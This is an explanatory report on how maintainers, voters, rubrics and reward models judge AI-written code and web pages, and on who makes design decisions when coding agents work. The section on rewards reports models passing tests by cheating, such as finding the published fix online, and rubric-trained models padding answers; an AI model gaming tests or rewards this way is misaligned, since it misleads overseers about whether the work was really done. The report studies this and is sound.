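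### Why refuse code that the project once accepted?

The study gives possible explanations other than taste for the 15 refused human patches, so they don't show that almost a third of a maintainer's decisions are taste. The tasks were old, and the projects may have raised or changed their standards since. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, although the researchers told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. A cautious reviewer might refuse a change that those checks would have cleared.

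Some merged code also has faults. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has open-source maintainers build benchmark tasks from their own projects. In 80% of the tasks in its *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Cognition reports that its reviews often found edge cases that the merged code handled badly, and a security hole in one project.

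Reviewers can also request changes to a patch that they consider nearly finished. The maintainers in METR's study rated how close each patch was to being ready to merge, and about 85% of the human patches scored 80% or higher. That is about 40 patches, eight more than they accepted, so at least eight of the 15 refused patches were rated nearly ready. The researchers take this as a sign of subjectivity in the last stage of review. They are probably right, but a small request can still be about a matter of fact, such as a case the code doesn't handle.

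To separate taste from other reasons for refusal, a researcher would need two maintainers to judge the same patch under the same standards and explain any disagreement. The study doesn't allow this comparison because it divided the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers. The 32% therefore seems better as a rough upper limit on the share of these patches that reviewers refused out of taste than as an estimate of that share.

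### Is it right to divide by 68%?

Dividing the raw score by 68% gives the share of good patches only if reviewers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and reject every bad one. Under those assumptions, a raw score of 34% means that half the patches were good. If reviewers also accepted one bad patch in ten, the same score would mean that only about 41% were good.

The division also raises the models' scores too much if some of the human patches deserved refusal, because a good patch would then have a better than 68% chance of being accepted. However, a maintainer who remembered a merged patch might have accepted it without careful review, which would make 68% too high and the models' adjusted scores too low.

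The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. By the usual calculation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would adjust a raw 34% to anything from 63% to 43%. METR's reported error margins leave out this uncertainty. Tests would still overstate acceptance, by an average of about 16 points if the baseline were 54% and 29 points if it were 80%.

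The adjusted figure is useful for comparing AI patches with human code that projects had already merged, but it doesn't predict how many AI patches a project would merge. The raw figure is a better guide to that, because real reviewers would be just as strict and nobody would divide the result by 68%. However, each model had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually read the comments and try again.

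The researchers make that point themselves, and say the results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. They also list as limitations the use of one benchmark and one agent setup, and the artificial review conditions. They found only weak evidence that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, and it nearly disappeared when they kept only the models that were the best available at release.

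### Newer models

The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is from 2025. According to The Decoder, Becker thinks even a twofold to tenfold gap closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes Cognition's benchmark, which has tested newer models. More than 20 maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a solution to each task. Some requirements are blockers, and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. Others, such as most points of style, only affect the score of a solution that clears the blockers. Tests and other programs check what they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

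In the harder version released in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, while the next model, Grok 4.7, scored 28.6%. These figures show that the leading models still often miss what maintainers want on difficult tasks. They can't be used to update the 24-point gap, because a zero can come from a bug as well as from a design the maintainer dislikes, and nobody compared the models with a human baseline. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has a stake in how these tools are measured.

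One of the tasks from Lu and colleagues shows how a maintainer can refuse code that behaves correctly. A C++ program prints warnings from many places, and the agent has to route them all through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. When a warning ran to several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, but under the maintainer's requirements, bypassing the function is a blocker.

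The objection is that if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. A developer can confirm this in a minute by making the change, but it takes much longer to find out whether anyone will ever need it. The task description asks for the function "in every instance" of a warning message, which a reader could take to cover only the line that begins with "warning:". So the agent may have misjudged an ambiguous request, but the objection isn't merely a matter of taste.

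### How far do programmers agree?

Reviewers of the same patch often disagree. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) covers 49,694 reviews from OpenStack, which makes cloud software, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions received both positive and negative scores. In one case, a reviewer gave a Qt patch the highest score and another blocked it because it didn't cover enough. They argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the patch's author abandoned it and sent no more patches to that project.

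When positive and negative scores were equally strong, projects eventually merged 71% of the patches, sometimes after a revision and sometimes after only a wait for a better time. Patches that contributors abandoned after strong disagreement often had problems outside the code, such as the release schedule or a colleague's rival solution. More tests won't settle a disagreement about timing, because it is a trade-off.

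Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (2018) asked developers whether patches were correct, then went back to some who had differed from the majority. Eight looked again, and five of them changed their answer.

In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), Java developers agreed little about the readability of code from a language model. Their agreement was 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Experience made little difference, with agreement of 0.04 among beginners and 0.16 among advanced developers. These figures may be low partly because most of the code was rated readable by majority vote. When most ratings are the same, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, so it is harder to score well above 0.

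*Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability* (2024) found much higher agreement, 0.78, among developers who all contributed regularly to a particular codebase. It used a different measure, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but a plausible reason for the difference is that people who work on the same code learn to find the same things readable.

Judging a running program may be easier than judging its source code. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), two experts ran pairs of programs and agreed on which they preferred 83.2% of the time, or 0.67 on a scale corrected for chance. They still tried out each program differently, and so noticed different things.

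These preferences affect which code reviewers accept. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), reviewers choosing between fixes for security flaws rated readability as the biggest influence on their decisions. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021) found that the patches OpenStack accepted followed common coding patterns more closely than the ones contributors abandoned. This may be because familiar code is easier to check, or because experienced contributors write code that is both more familiar and better.

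A reviewer's approval is also weak evidence that code works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-ran 30 changes that coding agents had written to make software faster and that projects had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine had no significant effect or made the software slower. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of a merged change later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same projects, and that little known at the time of merging predicted which changes would need one. Reviewers and tests miss different problems, so neither can replace the other.

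### Formatters, linters and style guides

Teams can end many arguments about style by setting a convention and letting a program enforce it. A formatter rewrites the layout of code without changing what the code does. Go's formatter, gofmt, turns `total:=a+b` into `total := a + b` and offers almost no choice of style, so teams that use it don't have to discuss spacing in reviews. A developer can check a patch by running the formatter and seeing whether it changes anything. The C++ project with the warnings has a check like this, so a model's patch fails if the formatter changes it.

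A linter looks for forbidden or suspicious patterns in code, such as an unused variable. Some of its rules catch likely bugs, and others enforce a team's choices, such as a 50-line limit on functions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Martin Fowler and Kent Beck, who wrote in 1999 that "no set of metrics rivals informed human intuition" for spotting badly structured code.

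Google's published standard for code review has rules for settling the remaining disagreements. Authors and reviewers should put technical facts and data above opinions and personal preferences, and follow the style guide on matters of style. If the author can show that several designs are equally sound, the reviewer should accept the author's choice. Under that last rule, a reviewer who prefers grid couldn't block a flexbox menu that works just as well. The reviewer could still argue that grid will be easier to change, but would have to give reasons.

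### Instruction files for agents

A coding agent often starts each task without the knowledge of a project's habits that a new colleague picks up over months of reviews. Many projects therefore keep a text file of instructions, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it begins. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found such a file in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories (a repository holds a project's code and its history).

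About 74% of these projects set rules on code conventions. This figure is approximate because a language model sorted the rules by topic, and a human reviewer agreed with it only about half the time. Some conventions conflict between projects. Among projects with rules on how to describe a change, 7.5% forbid the agent to credit an AI, and fewer require it. Among files with rules for code reviewers, 7.0% ask reviewers to check style and 7.7% tell them not to quibble over it. An agent can't infer these choices from general knowledge of good code, so it is useful to write them down.

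Studies of whether the files help have mostly measured whether the code passes tests, not whether reviewers accept it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects, with and without the projects' own files. The files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two agents on up to 17 tasks each and also found no clear difference. With the file, Claude Code's pass rate rose from 53.3% to 55.6% and Codex's fell from 58.8% to 56.9%. That experiment was so small that it could have missed even a large effect.

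In both studies, success meant passing tests. An instruction to use double quotation marks in Python can't make a failing program pass, so the results don't show whether the files make code more acceptable to a maintainer. Some evidence suggests that agents follow the files' instructions. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a project's file mentioned it, and almost never when it didn't. They conclude that the files are useful for practices an agent wouldn't otherwise expect.

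Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected the instruction files of 268 real repositories and 6,541 changes that agents had made under those instructions. They had a language model write small programs to check whether each change obeyed each rule, and could test 2,053 rules this way. Agents followed 54.4% of these rules in every relevant change and 37.3% in none.

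The split is exaggerated because about a quarter of the rules had only one relevant change, so they could only score 0% or 100%. The checks were also imperfect. The researchers inspected 94 of them and found that 71.3% tested the rule correctly. A common fault was treating an example in the file as the rule itself, which would fail code that followed the rule in another way. The figures also don't show how often the agents would have followed the rules without being told to.

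Many instructions never reached this stage. Of the 8,726 that were clear and concrete, at least a quarter leave no trace in the code. One example is "Run the linter", because tidy code looks the same whether or not the agent ran it. The project can solve this by running the linter itself on every pull request. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks. It reports that compliance was 88.3% with ContextCov and 67.0% when the agent only had the rules in its prompt.

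### What a rule can't settle in advance

An agent can follow a project's written conventions and still produce a patch that any maintainer would refuse, because the conventions may be out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* summarises an experiment by Xu and Wu in which the instruction file no longer matched the code. The agents followed the file in about 90% of their choices. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's tests then failed in 17 of those runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions made the agents follow the code instead in 91.4% of their choices.

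The people who wrote a rule may also not have anticipated the situation. According to Zarzycki, 74% of the instructions in these files come without a reason. If a file forbids new libraries without explaining why, an agent that needs one for a security fix can't tell whether an exception would be acceptable. It might be if the team wanted to avoid extra downloads, but it might not be if they had a legal worry about licences.

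Other decisions depend on details that appear only once the work begins. In one task Khatri examined, a program had to renew its login before it expired, but the agent waited for a request to fail and then tried again. The project's instruction file didn't cover this choice. Cognition lists reusing a project's existing code among the preferences that people seldom state. An instruction file can tell an agent to reuse code, but someone still has to judge whether an existing function is close enough to the new need or whether adapting it would make both uses harder to follow.

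Maintainers can add a rule after each refusal. The C++ project could require every line of a warning to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, and a linter could probably enforce it. The rule would prevent that mistake from recurring, but it wouldn't help an agent decide how much of the program to change when a request is ambiguous.

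## Web pages ranked by people's votes

In a public contest between web pages, voters choose the page they prefer and don't have to explain why, whereas a maintainer who refuses a patch usually gives a reason. The votes determine how the models rank, and AI developers also use votes like these in training.

### How votes become a rating

The company Arena runs a contest called Code Arena. A visitor types a request, such as "Build a simple chess game", and two models each build it. The visitor tries both versions without seeing the models' names, then picks one. Arena asks voters to consider whether the page works and matches the request, as well as its design and taste, but each voter makes a single choice that covers all of these. On 4 December, Arena's ranking for HTML pages included 165 models and 218,358 votes (Arena, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra was first with a rating of 1,854, 18 points ahead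 of the next model.

The voters also choose what the models build. Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests into seven overlapping categories. The largest, at about 29%, covers pages based on a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Other categories include company websites, dashboards and games.

The organisers can narrow the contest before anyone votes. LMArena's *WebDev Arena* describes the original version, which opened in December 2024. Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post, also titled *WebDev Arena*, that it was really a test of the web tools React, TypeScript and Tailwind.

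A similar contest, DesignArena, sends each request to four models. Voters compare the results in pairs, then compare the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other. A fifth comparison breaks the tie for second place. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, every vote counts equally, whether or not the voter is a professional designer.

Both contests use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a positive number called its strength. The strengths predict how often one model will beat another, and a program adjusts them until the predictions fit the votes as well as possible. DesignArena then converts each strength into a rating:

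```
chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)
rating = 400 × log10(strength)
```

If model A has a 100-point lead over model B, its strength is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times B's. A should therefore win 1.78 / (1.78 + 1), or about 64%, of the votes between them, with the other 36% going to B's pages. An 18-point lead, like GPT-6.2 Astra's over the runner-up, corresponds to about 53% of the votes. In Arena's overall web ranking of 19 June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led GLM-5.2 by 61 points, which corresponds to about 59%.

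Each vote compares a new pair of pages, so the 36% don't necessarily have unusual taste. The higher-rated model may have produced a chess game that crashed, for example. The rating combines differences in taste with differences in how well each attempt turned out.

### What the rating leaves out

An overall rating estimates these voters' pooled preference across everything they asked for, so it can't show that a model is better at games than at company websites. When Arena ranked models by category, GPT-5.5 High did especially well on games and simulations, while Meta's Muse-Spark stood out on company websites and consumer apps.

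Even a category ranking may be a poor guide for a particular user. A bakery needs a page that its own customers like, but few of them voted. Voters can also easily miss accessibility problems, because someone using a mouse has little reason to try the page with a keyboard. Code Arena displays the source code, but people can vote without reading it, and they won't have to maintain it.

Some of what voters dislike can be checked. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Arena's staff, turned users' complaints about model-built games into requirements. For example, a complaint that the player falls through platforms becomes a requirement that the player can stand on them, which anyone can test by playing the game. A vote against the game could be about its platforms or its colours, and the rating treats both the same.

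### How far voters, experts and models agree

For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had two experts rejudge 100 pairs of pages from WebDev Arena. On 50 pairs, they also tried giving the experts a rubric, a written list of yes-or-no questions about what each page should contain and do.

| Comparison | Agreement with ties | Agreement without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and original voters | 53.0% | 77.4% |
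| One expert and the other | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| One expert and the other, using a rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |

Much of the disagreement was about whether either page was better. With ties left out, the experts chose the same page 91.3% of the time, which is too often for their choices to be purely personal taste. They may have noticed the same faults, or learned to like the same things.

The rubric nearly removed the disagreement over ties. Like a team's style guide, a rubric makes people agree more often, whether or not they are looking for the right things. But it can also correct mistakes. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that rubrics made human judges less likely to choose impressive-looking pages that didn't work.

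Developers also use language models as judges, because people are slow and expensive. Li and colleagues tested this on 654 pairs of pages that experts had labelled using rubrics. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the labels 70.3% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people. When the researchers swapped the order of the pages, GPT-4.1 made the same choice only 83.3% of the time, and most of its inconsistent answers favoured whichever page came second. Models also rejected a page whose rating row was called "Presentation" because the word in the rubric was "Demonstration", despite instructions to accept equivalents. This resembles the bug-fix tests that rejected correct code for using a different function name.

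Those models are now old, but Chi and colleagues got similar results with newer ones on 6,858 votes from Code Arena. Gemini 3 Flash predicted 65.6% of the votes when it could read only the code, and 69.1% when it also had a recording of another model using each page. Guessing would score 50%, because the researchers had removed ties. A score of 100% isn't a realistic target if experts match the original voters only about 77% of the time, though that figure is only a rough ceiling because the two studies used different votes.

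Model judges can rank models well while often being wrong about individual pages. The Qwen team had model judges score pages from eight models on 671 tasks. The judges' rankings of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, where 1 means the same order. But when comparing two pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. Guessing would do better, so the figure probably counts many ties as disagreements. Errors on single pages can cancel out in a ranking, but they matter more in training, where the judge scores one page at a time.

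### Rewards from tests and rewards from votes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For a bug fix, the reward can come from tests. Models can learn to pass the tests by cheating, for example by finding the published fix online. In the Qwen team's experiments, a model passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut in 28.6% of attempts, averaged over three benchmarks. Penalising such shortcuts during training cut the rate to 0.6%.

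No test can show which of two working pages looks better, so developers can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's votes. Chi and colleagues did this with 20,160 pairs of pages. Their reward model gives each page a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first page:

```
chance of preferring page 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(score of page 2 − score of page 1))
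```

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, applied to web pages instead of language models. If the first page scores one point higher than the second, the predicted chance that a voter prefers it is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the votes people cast more probable.

Chi and colleagues then used a reward model of this kind to train a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, on about 14,000 requests for web pages. A program clicked and typed at random on each finished page, and the reward model scored a recording of the result without seeing the code. For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward model that saw only the code.

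The copy trained on recordings wrote 35.7% less code than the other copy, and 88.5% of its pages built successfully, compared with 81.3%. Among pages that worked, its win rate was also 6.7 percentage points higher than the original model's. But an automated judge calibrated to Arena's data decided those wins, so the result depends on agreement between two models that each approximate the voters' preferences. Each copy also scored higher than the other on its own reward model, as one would expect if training fits a copy to its particular reward model. The method left out games, because random clicking rarely plays them properly. Even the most accurate reward model in the study mispredicted roughly three votes in ten.

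A developer who doubts a high score from a test-based reward can check whether the bug is gone. A high score from a preference model is harder to challenge, because the developer can check that the page works but has to ask more people whether it looks good.

### Rewards from a written rubric

Developers can also have a model score each page against a rubric. The Qwen team's rubrics averaged 25.9 items per task. About 38% of the items concerned function, 13% visual quality and 13% layout. Whoever designs the rubric therefore influences how much appearance counts, even though a model does the scoring.

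The team's earlier judges scored screenshots, with or without the source code. Models trained on those scores wrote longer and longer stylesheets and scripts, which raised the scores without a matching improvement in the pages. The newer judge scores a recording of a program using the page in a browser, and code length stayed stable when models were trained on its scores. The team then had a model build four pages for each request and trained it on the ones this judge favoured. The model's score on the team's human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

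A more careful judge can't make up for something missing from the rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that beat its original version when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared whole responses. The rubric rewarded covering everything and did less to penalise padding, factual errors and irrelevant material.

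Automated rewards can match people's opinions fairly well on a fixed set of pages. In *WebGen-R1* (2026), three front-end developers rated 101 generated websites, and their ratings correlated at 0.76 with the reward. The match could weaken during training, because training pushes the model toward pages that score well, and these may include some that people don't like.

### A dozen designs for 73 businesses

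Many people have noticed that web pages built by models look alike. *One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) studied 73 websites that graduate students built with AI tools, mostly Lovable. Each student worked for a different real business, and the marking criteria rewarded original design that "avoids generic AI aesthetics".

The researchers used an image model to measure how similar the homepages looked. In one analysis, 64 of the 73 sites (88%) fell into six groups. The 21 sites in the largest group had a banner above a grid of identical cards, and they included two IT firms, a barber and an app about credit-card rewards. More than half of the 73 sites used one of two typefaces for their headings. By a measure that counts similar pages as less than one design each, the sites contained about 12 distinct designs.

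The number of groups ranged from three to twelve when the researchers changed the settings, so six groups is only a convenient description. They haven't yet checked the image model's scores against people's impressions, or compared these sites with ones that people made without AI. Small-business websites already had a lot in common, and the students shared a teacher and an assignment. The study therefore shows that the designs were concentrated, but not how much of this the AI caused.

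The students may not have been able to tell how unusual their sites were, as this had no detectable link to their satisfaction or sense of control. A preliminary analysis of nine recorded sessions found that only 3.4% of 440 spoken judgments about the pages mentioned originality. A student who sees one attractive page can't know that a classmate has nearly the same one, just as a developer can't detect a bias towards one cloud company from a single project.

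Votes could make the problem worse. Boussioux and colleagues cite research in which people preferred typical designs at first but came to prefer unusual ones after seeing them repeatedly. Most voters in a contest see each page only once, so a reward model trained on their choices might learn to favour typical designs, though none of these studies tests this.

Developers know that model-built pages tend to look alike. *Mine, Sample, Render* (2026) cites a 2025 account by Anthropic of the design habits that recur in them. To vary the designs, the paper collects hundreds of design attributes from 10,000 existing pages and has the model build from different combinations of them. This made the pages more varied for every model tested. In one version, though, the attributes came from simple, computer-generated pages, and variety doesn't ensure that a design suits the business. *InfiniteWeb* (2026)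 instead gives the model a screenshot of a real website as a guide.

Both methods make design choices before the model can default to its usual designs. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and Gao (2026) would prefer that people make more of these choices themselves. They argue that tools should add some deliberate friction so that people stop to question the default design.

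Suppose a bakery's owner asks for "a warm, welcoming site" and accepts the first page, which has a cream background and an elegant heading. Its look is a blend of the pages the model learned from, the tool's templates, and whatever votes and rubrics the developer used in training. The voters may have been comparing chess games, and the rubric writers may never have thought about bakeries. Accepting the page isn't a mistake, and the owner may like it very much. But if the owner asks for the dark green tiles and hand-painted lettering of the actual shop, more of the page's look will come from the owner's taste.

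## Who makes the open decisions when a model writes the code

A bakery owner who asks for "a warm, welcoming site" chooses the tone and leaves the colours, typeface and layout to the model. A coding agent makes many more decisions like these, because a single request can start a long series of steps that nobody watches. Tests can catch some of its mistakes, but the agent also settles trade-offs and matters of taste, and the developer may not know there was anything to decide.

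### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is the largest attempt to measure which decisions users make and which the model makes. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. It also sorted them into planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, and execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

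Anthropic's summary is that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. This fits the averages, but the averages depend on how decisions are classified. For example, the choice of programming language counts as execution, although it affects which libraries the program can use and who can maintain it.

Suppose a developer asks for a page of events and says it will be finished when the dates are in order. Claude decides to keep the events in a database instead of a file, and writes the program in Python. The developer has made two of the three planning decisions, or 67%. If the choice of Python counted as planning too, the developer's share would be 50%. Counting decisions also gives each one the same weight, so a developer could make nine small planning decisions, leave the most important one to Claude, and still have a 90% share.

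Using a model to classify sessions adds some uncertainty. Anthropic compared some of its labels with automatic records and found that over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. But those records can't show who chose an approach. A model reading a transcript might also overlook a decision that nobody discussed, such as whether to merge two intervals that touch. Anthropic was studying its own product, and it left out sessions that run without a person, which make up a substantial share of use. Users presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions.

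Leaving the execution to an agent can be reasonable. When the model rated a user as an expert in the task, each prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude, compared with five for a novice, and to about five times as much text. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce, and notices when it mishandles a month-end case. The accountant can specify what the script must do and check the result, and may have no reason to care which language it is in.

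### What engineers kept for themselves

An earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate work to AI when it was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. Most kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that called for "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. The teachers in Punjab similarly let AI draft material they could check against a textbook or a rubric.

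The engineers said this boundary keeps changing. Over six months, design and planning grew from 1% to 10% of the staff's use of Claude Code. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps, at first only for unfamiliar routes and eventually for the daily commute, trusting that the app had "considered all options". That trust is sensible when the driver wants the fastest route, because routes can be ranked by travel time. It works less well for choosing between a fast road and a scenic one, because considering every option doesn't reveal which the driver would enjoy more. Many design decisions also depend on preferences like this.

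The survey's respondents worked for the company that makes the model, and they used Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now old. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, though they may have understood "fully delegate" in different ways. The survey also relied on respondents knowing which decisions they had kept for themselves.

### Students who said they had decided

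People may not always know who makes the open decisions when a model writes the code, according to Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*. They studied 43 students on a software architecture course at the University of Victoria in Canada. Architecture is how a program is divided into parts and how those parts communicate. In teams of four or five, the students spent a semester designing and building a web application. Their teachers encouraged them to use AI to write code, expecting this to leave more time for design.

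The researchers collected three surveys and held focus groups with eight of the 16 teams. When asked whether AI had made architectural decisions, students repeatedly said it hadn't. One said the team used AI for research, but "the actual decisions were more based on our own knowledge". Their examples of AI use made this harder to accept. One student had used it to find out which files were needed for a working backend (the part of a web application that runs on the server) "and what to fill into those files".

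Cassee and colleagues argue that a request like this hands much of the architecture over to the model. The first files and modules largely determine how the program divides into parts, and here they also determined how the backend would exchange data with the frontend. The researchers don't think the students misrepresented what they did. The students were short of time and new to the tools, so they asked for help getting started, perhaps without recognising how important the decisions in those first files were.

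This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The denial and the example quoted here came from two different students, so they don't show anyone contradicting themselves. The study is an interpretation of what students said and wrote, and by design it doesn't count how many gave up decisions in this way. A stronger test would compare each team's account with its conversations with the AI and the first version of its code.

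Other comments suggest that some students accepted work they couldn't judge. When the moderator asked what they did with information they didn't know how to check, one answered, "I would try to keep going," another said, "Cross your fingers," and four more nodded. One student pointed out that an AI will simply complete a design, so "you don't actually see the issues".

The teachers had planned for students to handle the architecture while AI helped with the code, which is close to Anthropic's division between planning and execution. But Anthropic would probably classify choosing which files to create as execution. If a student asked Claude to set up a backend, Anthropic could therefore classify the student as making most of the planning decisions, even if Claude chose the architecture.

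Some students took back control during the course by editing the AI's plan before it wrote anything, having it work in small steps they could test, and asking it to explain its code. Halfway through, the teachers had given a lecture and a lab on working this way.

### Putting decisions to the programmer

Reviewing a plan helps only if the reader notices the decisions in it. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that presents the decisions as separate questions. The paper's example is an academic conference website where authors submit papers and reviewers assess them. The programmer wants to restrict who can see what on each paper's page.

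After the programmer types this goal, Aporia generates yes-or-no questions and shows five at a time. One is whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. Clicking it shows the case for each answer, with links to the relevant code. The programmer can answer yes and add that reviewers shouldn't see authors' names either. The answer goes into an editable list called the Decision Bank, and an agent writes tests for it. When the programmer is satisfied with the list, another agent writes the program and runs the tests.

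An ordinary agent might put the same choice in the middle of a long plan, as a sentence about hiding reviewers' names from authors. A programmer could approve the plan without noticing that reviewers would still see the authors' names.

To test Aporia, Kasibatla and colleagues recruited 14 programmers, six of them professionals. Each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the main difference was how people worked with it. With Aporia, participants made 13.5 times as many decisions in response to questions as they did with Claude Code, which is unsurprising because Aporia is built around questions and Claude Code asked them only occasionally. They also made about three times as many decisions overall with Aporia. This result is more informative, although the researchers had to judge what counted as a decision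 in the Claude Code conversations.

Participants then described from memory how their programs behaved, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the code. One participant wrote that people unconnected with a paper could see nothing, but they could open its PDF. On average, 12.1% of the rules people described conflicted with the code when they had used Claude Code, and 4.7% when they had used Aporia. People described 10 or 11 rules each, so they made roughly 1.3 mistakes per person with Claude Code and 0.5 with Aporia. Based on the raw averages, the reduction is about 61%. Kasibatla and colleagues report 79%, from a statistical model that also accounts for the task and the order in which people used the tools.

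Seven participants voiced doubts about their Claude Code designs when they had to describe them. One said, "I was not careful enough to approve the plan." Aporia seems to have moved some of that thinking to before the agent wrote the code, when decisions are easier to change. The study had only 14 participants and didn't assess whether the decisions were better.

Asking people questions doesn't guarantee careful answers, either. One participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them. The same person added a rule excluding reviewers who had mentored or funded a paper's authors, although the site had no data on mentoring or funding. Four participants found some of the questions irrelevant. Hardly anyone read the tests closely, and participants rated them 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 for the Decision Bank.

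Because Aporia writes a test for every decision, it can handle only choices that affect how the program behaves. It would have no good way to record a choice between two databases that pass the same tests, or a preference about names. The researchers picked tasks with many open decisions, and they don't claim that the method suits bug fixes. Many participants said they would use it for critical work or when they weren't sure what they wanted, but would prefer an ordinary agent for small edits.

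### What AI companies ask of their models

Without a tool like Aporia, the model has to judge which decisions to raise. Two AI companies have published documents that describe how they want their models to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training.

Under the constitution, Claude should consider preferences that people don't state. For example, someone who asks for a bug fix probably wants the program to stay in the same language. They probably also want the rest of the program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, without necessarily fixing them. If Claude disagrees with how the user wants the fix done, it can object but should still try to do it the user's way. Claude shouldn't assume too much about what people "really" want, and should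 ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has similar rules. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, stating its assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. It should avoid trivial questions by assuming the user wants what an average, reasonable person would want. Agents have to be more careful because they act as well as answer. They should agree with the user on what they may do and spend and when to stop for approval, and they should prefer steps that are easy to reverse.

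The spec warns against asking for approval too often, because people who have to confirm trivial steps may start confirming everything automatically. The participant who kept clicking yes in Aporia had apparently started doing this.

These rules come from the October 2025 version of the spec, which OpenAI has since revised, most recently in August 2026. The *Model Release Notes* don't mention any change to the rules on ambiguity, but the August revision included small changes that the notes don't describe.

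Models don't always behave as these documents ask. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the company's models do. It also argues that more capable models will still need written rules, because intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective measures of success, such as mathematics, but doesn't determine which trade-offs to make. The argument is about ethics, but it also applies to trade-offs in code, such as how long the shop should keep its exchange rates.

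### "Add a database"

Suppose a shop's program keeps its orders in a text file, and the developer tells an agent to "add a database". Two common choices are SQLite, which stores a whole database in one file, and PostgreSQL, which runs as a separate program that several servers can share. Neither company's document discusses this request, but their rules suggest how an agent should handle the decisions in it:

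| Decision | What the agent should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which database, if the shop already uses PostgreSQL for its customers | Use PostgreSQL without raising it | The project has a convention |
| How to name the columns | Follow the existing names without raising it | The developer can see the names and change them |
| SQLite or PostgreSQL, in a new project with one server | Choose one and say so | Either works, and changing is still easy |
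| Whether to keep the price at the time of sale | Keep it and say so | The shop may not be able to recover it later |
| Whether to pay for a hosted database | Ask | It spends money and sends customers' data to another company |
| Whether to delete the old file of orders | Ask, or leave the file alone | The agent may be unable to undo it |

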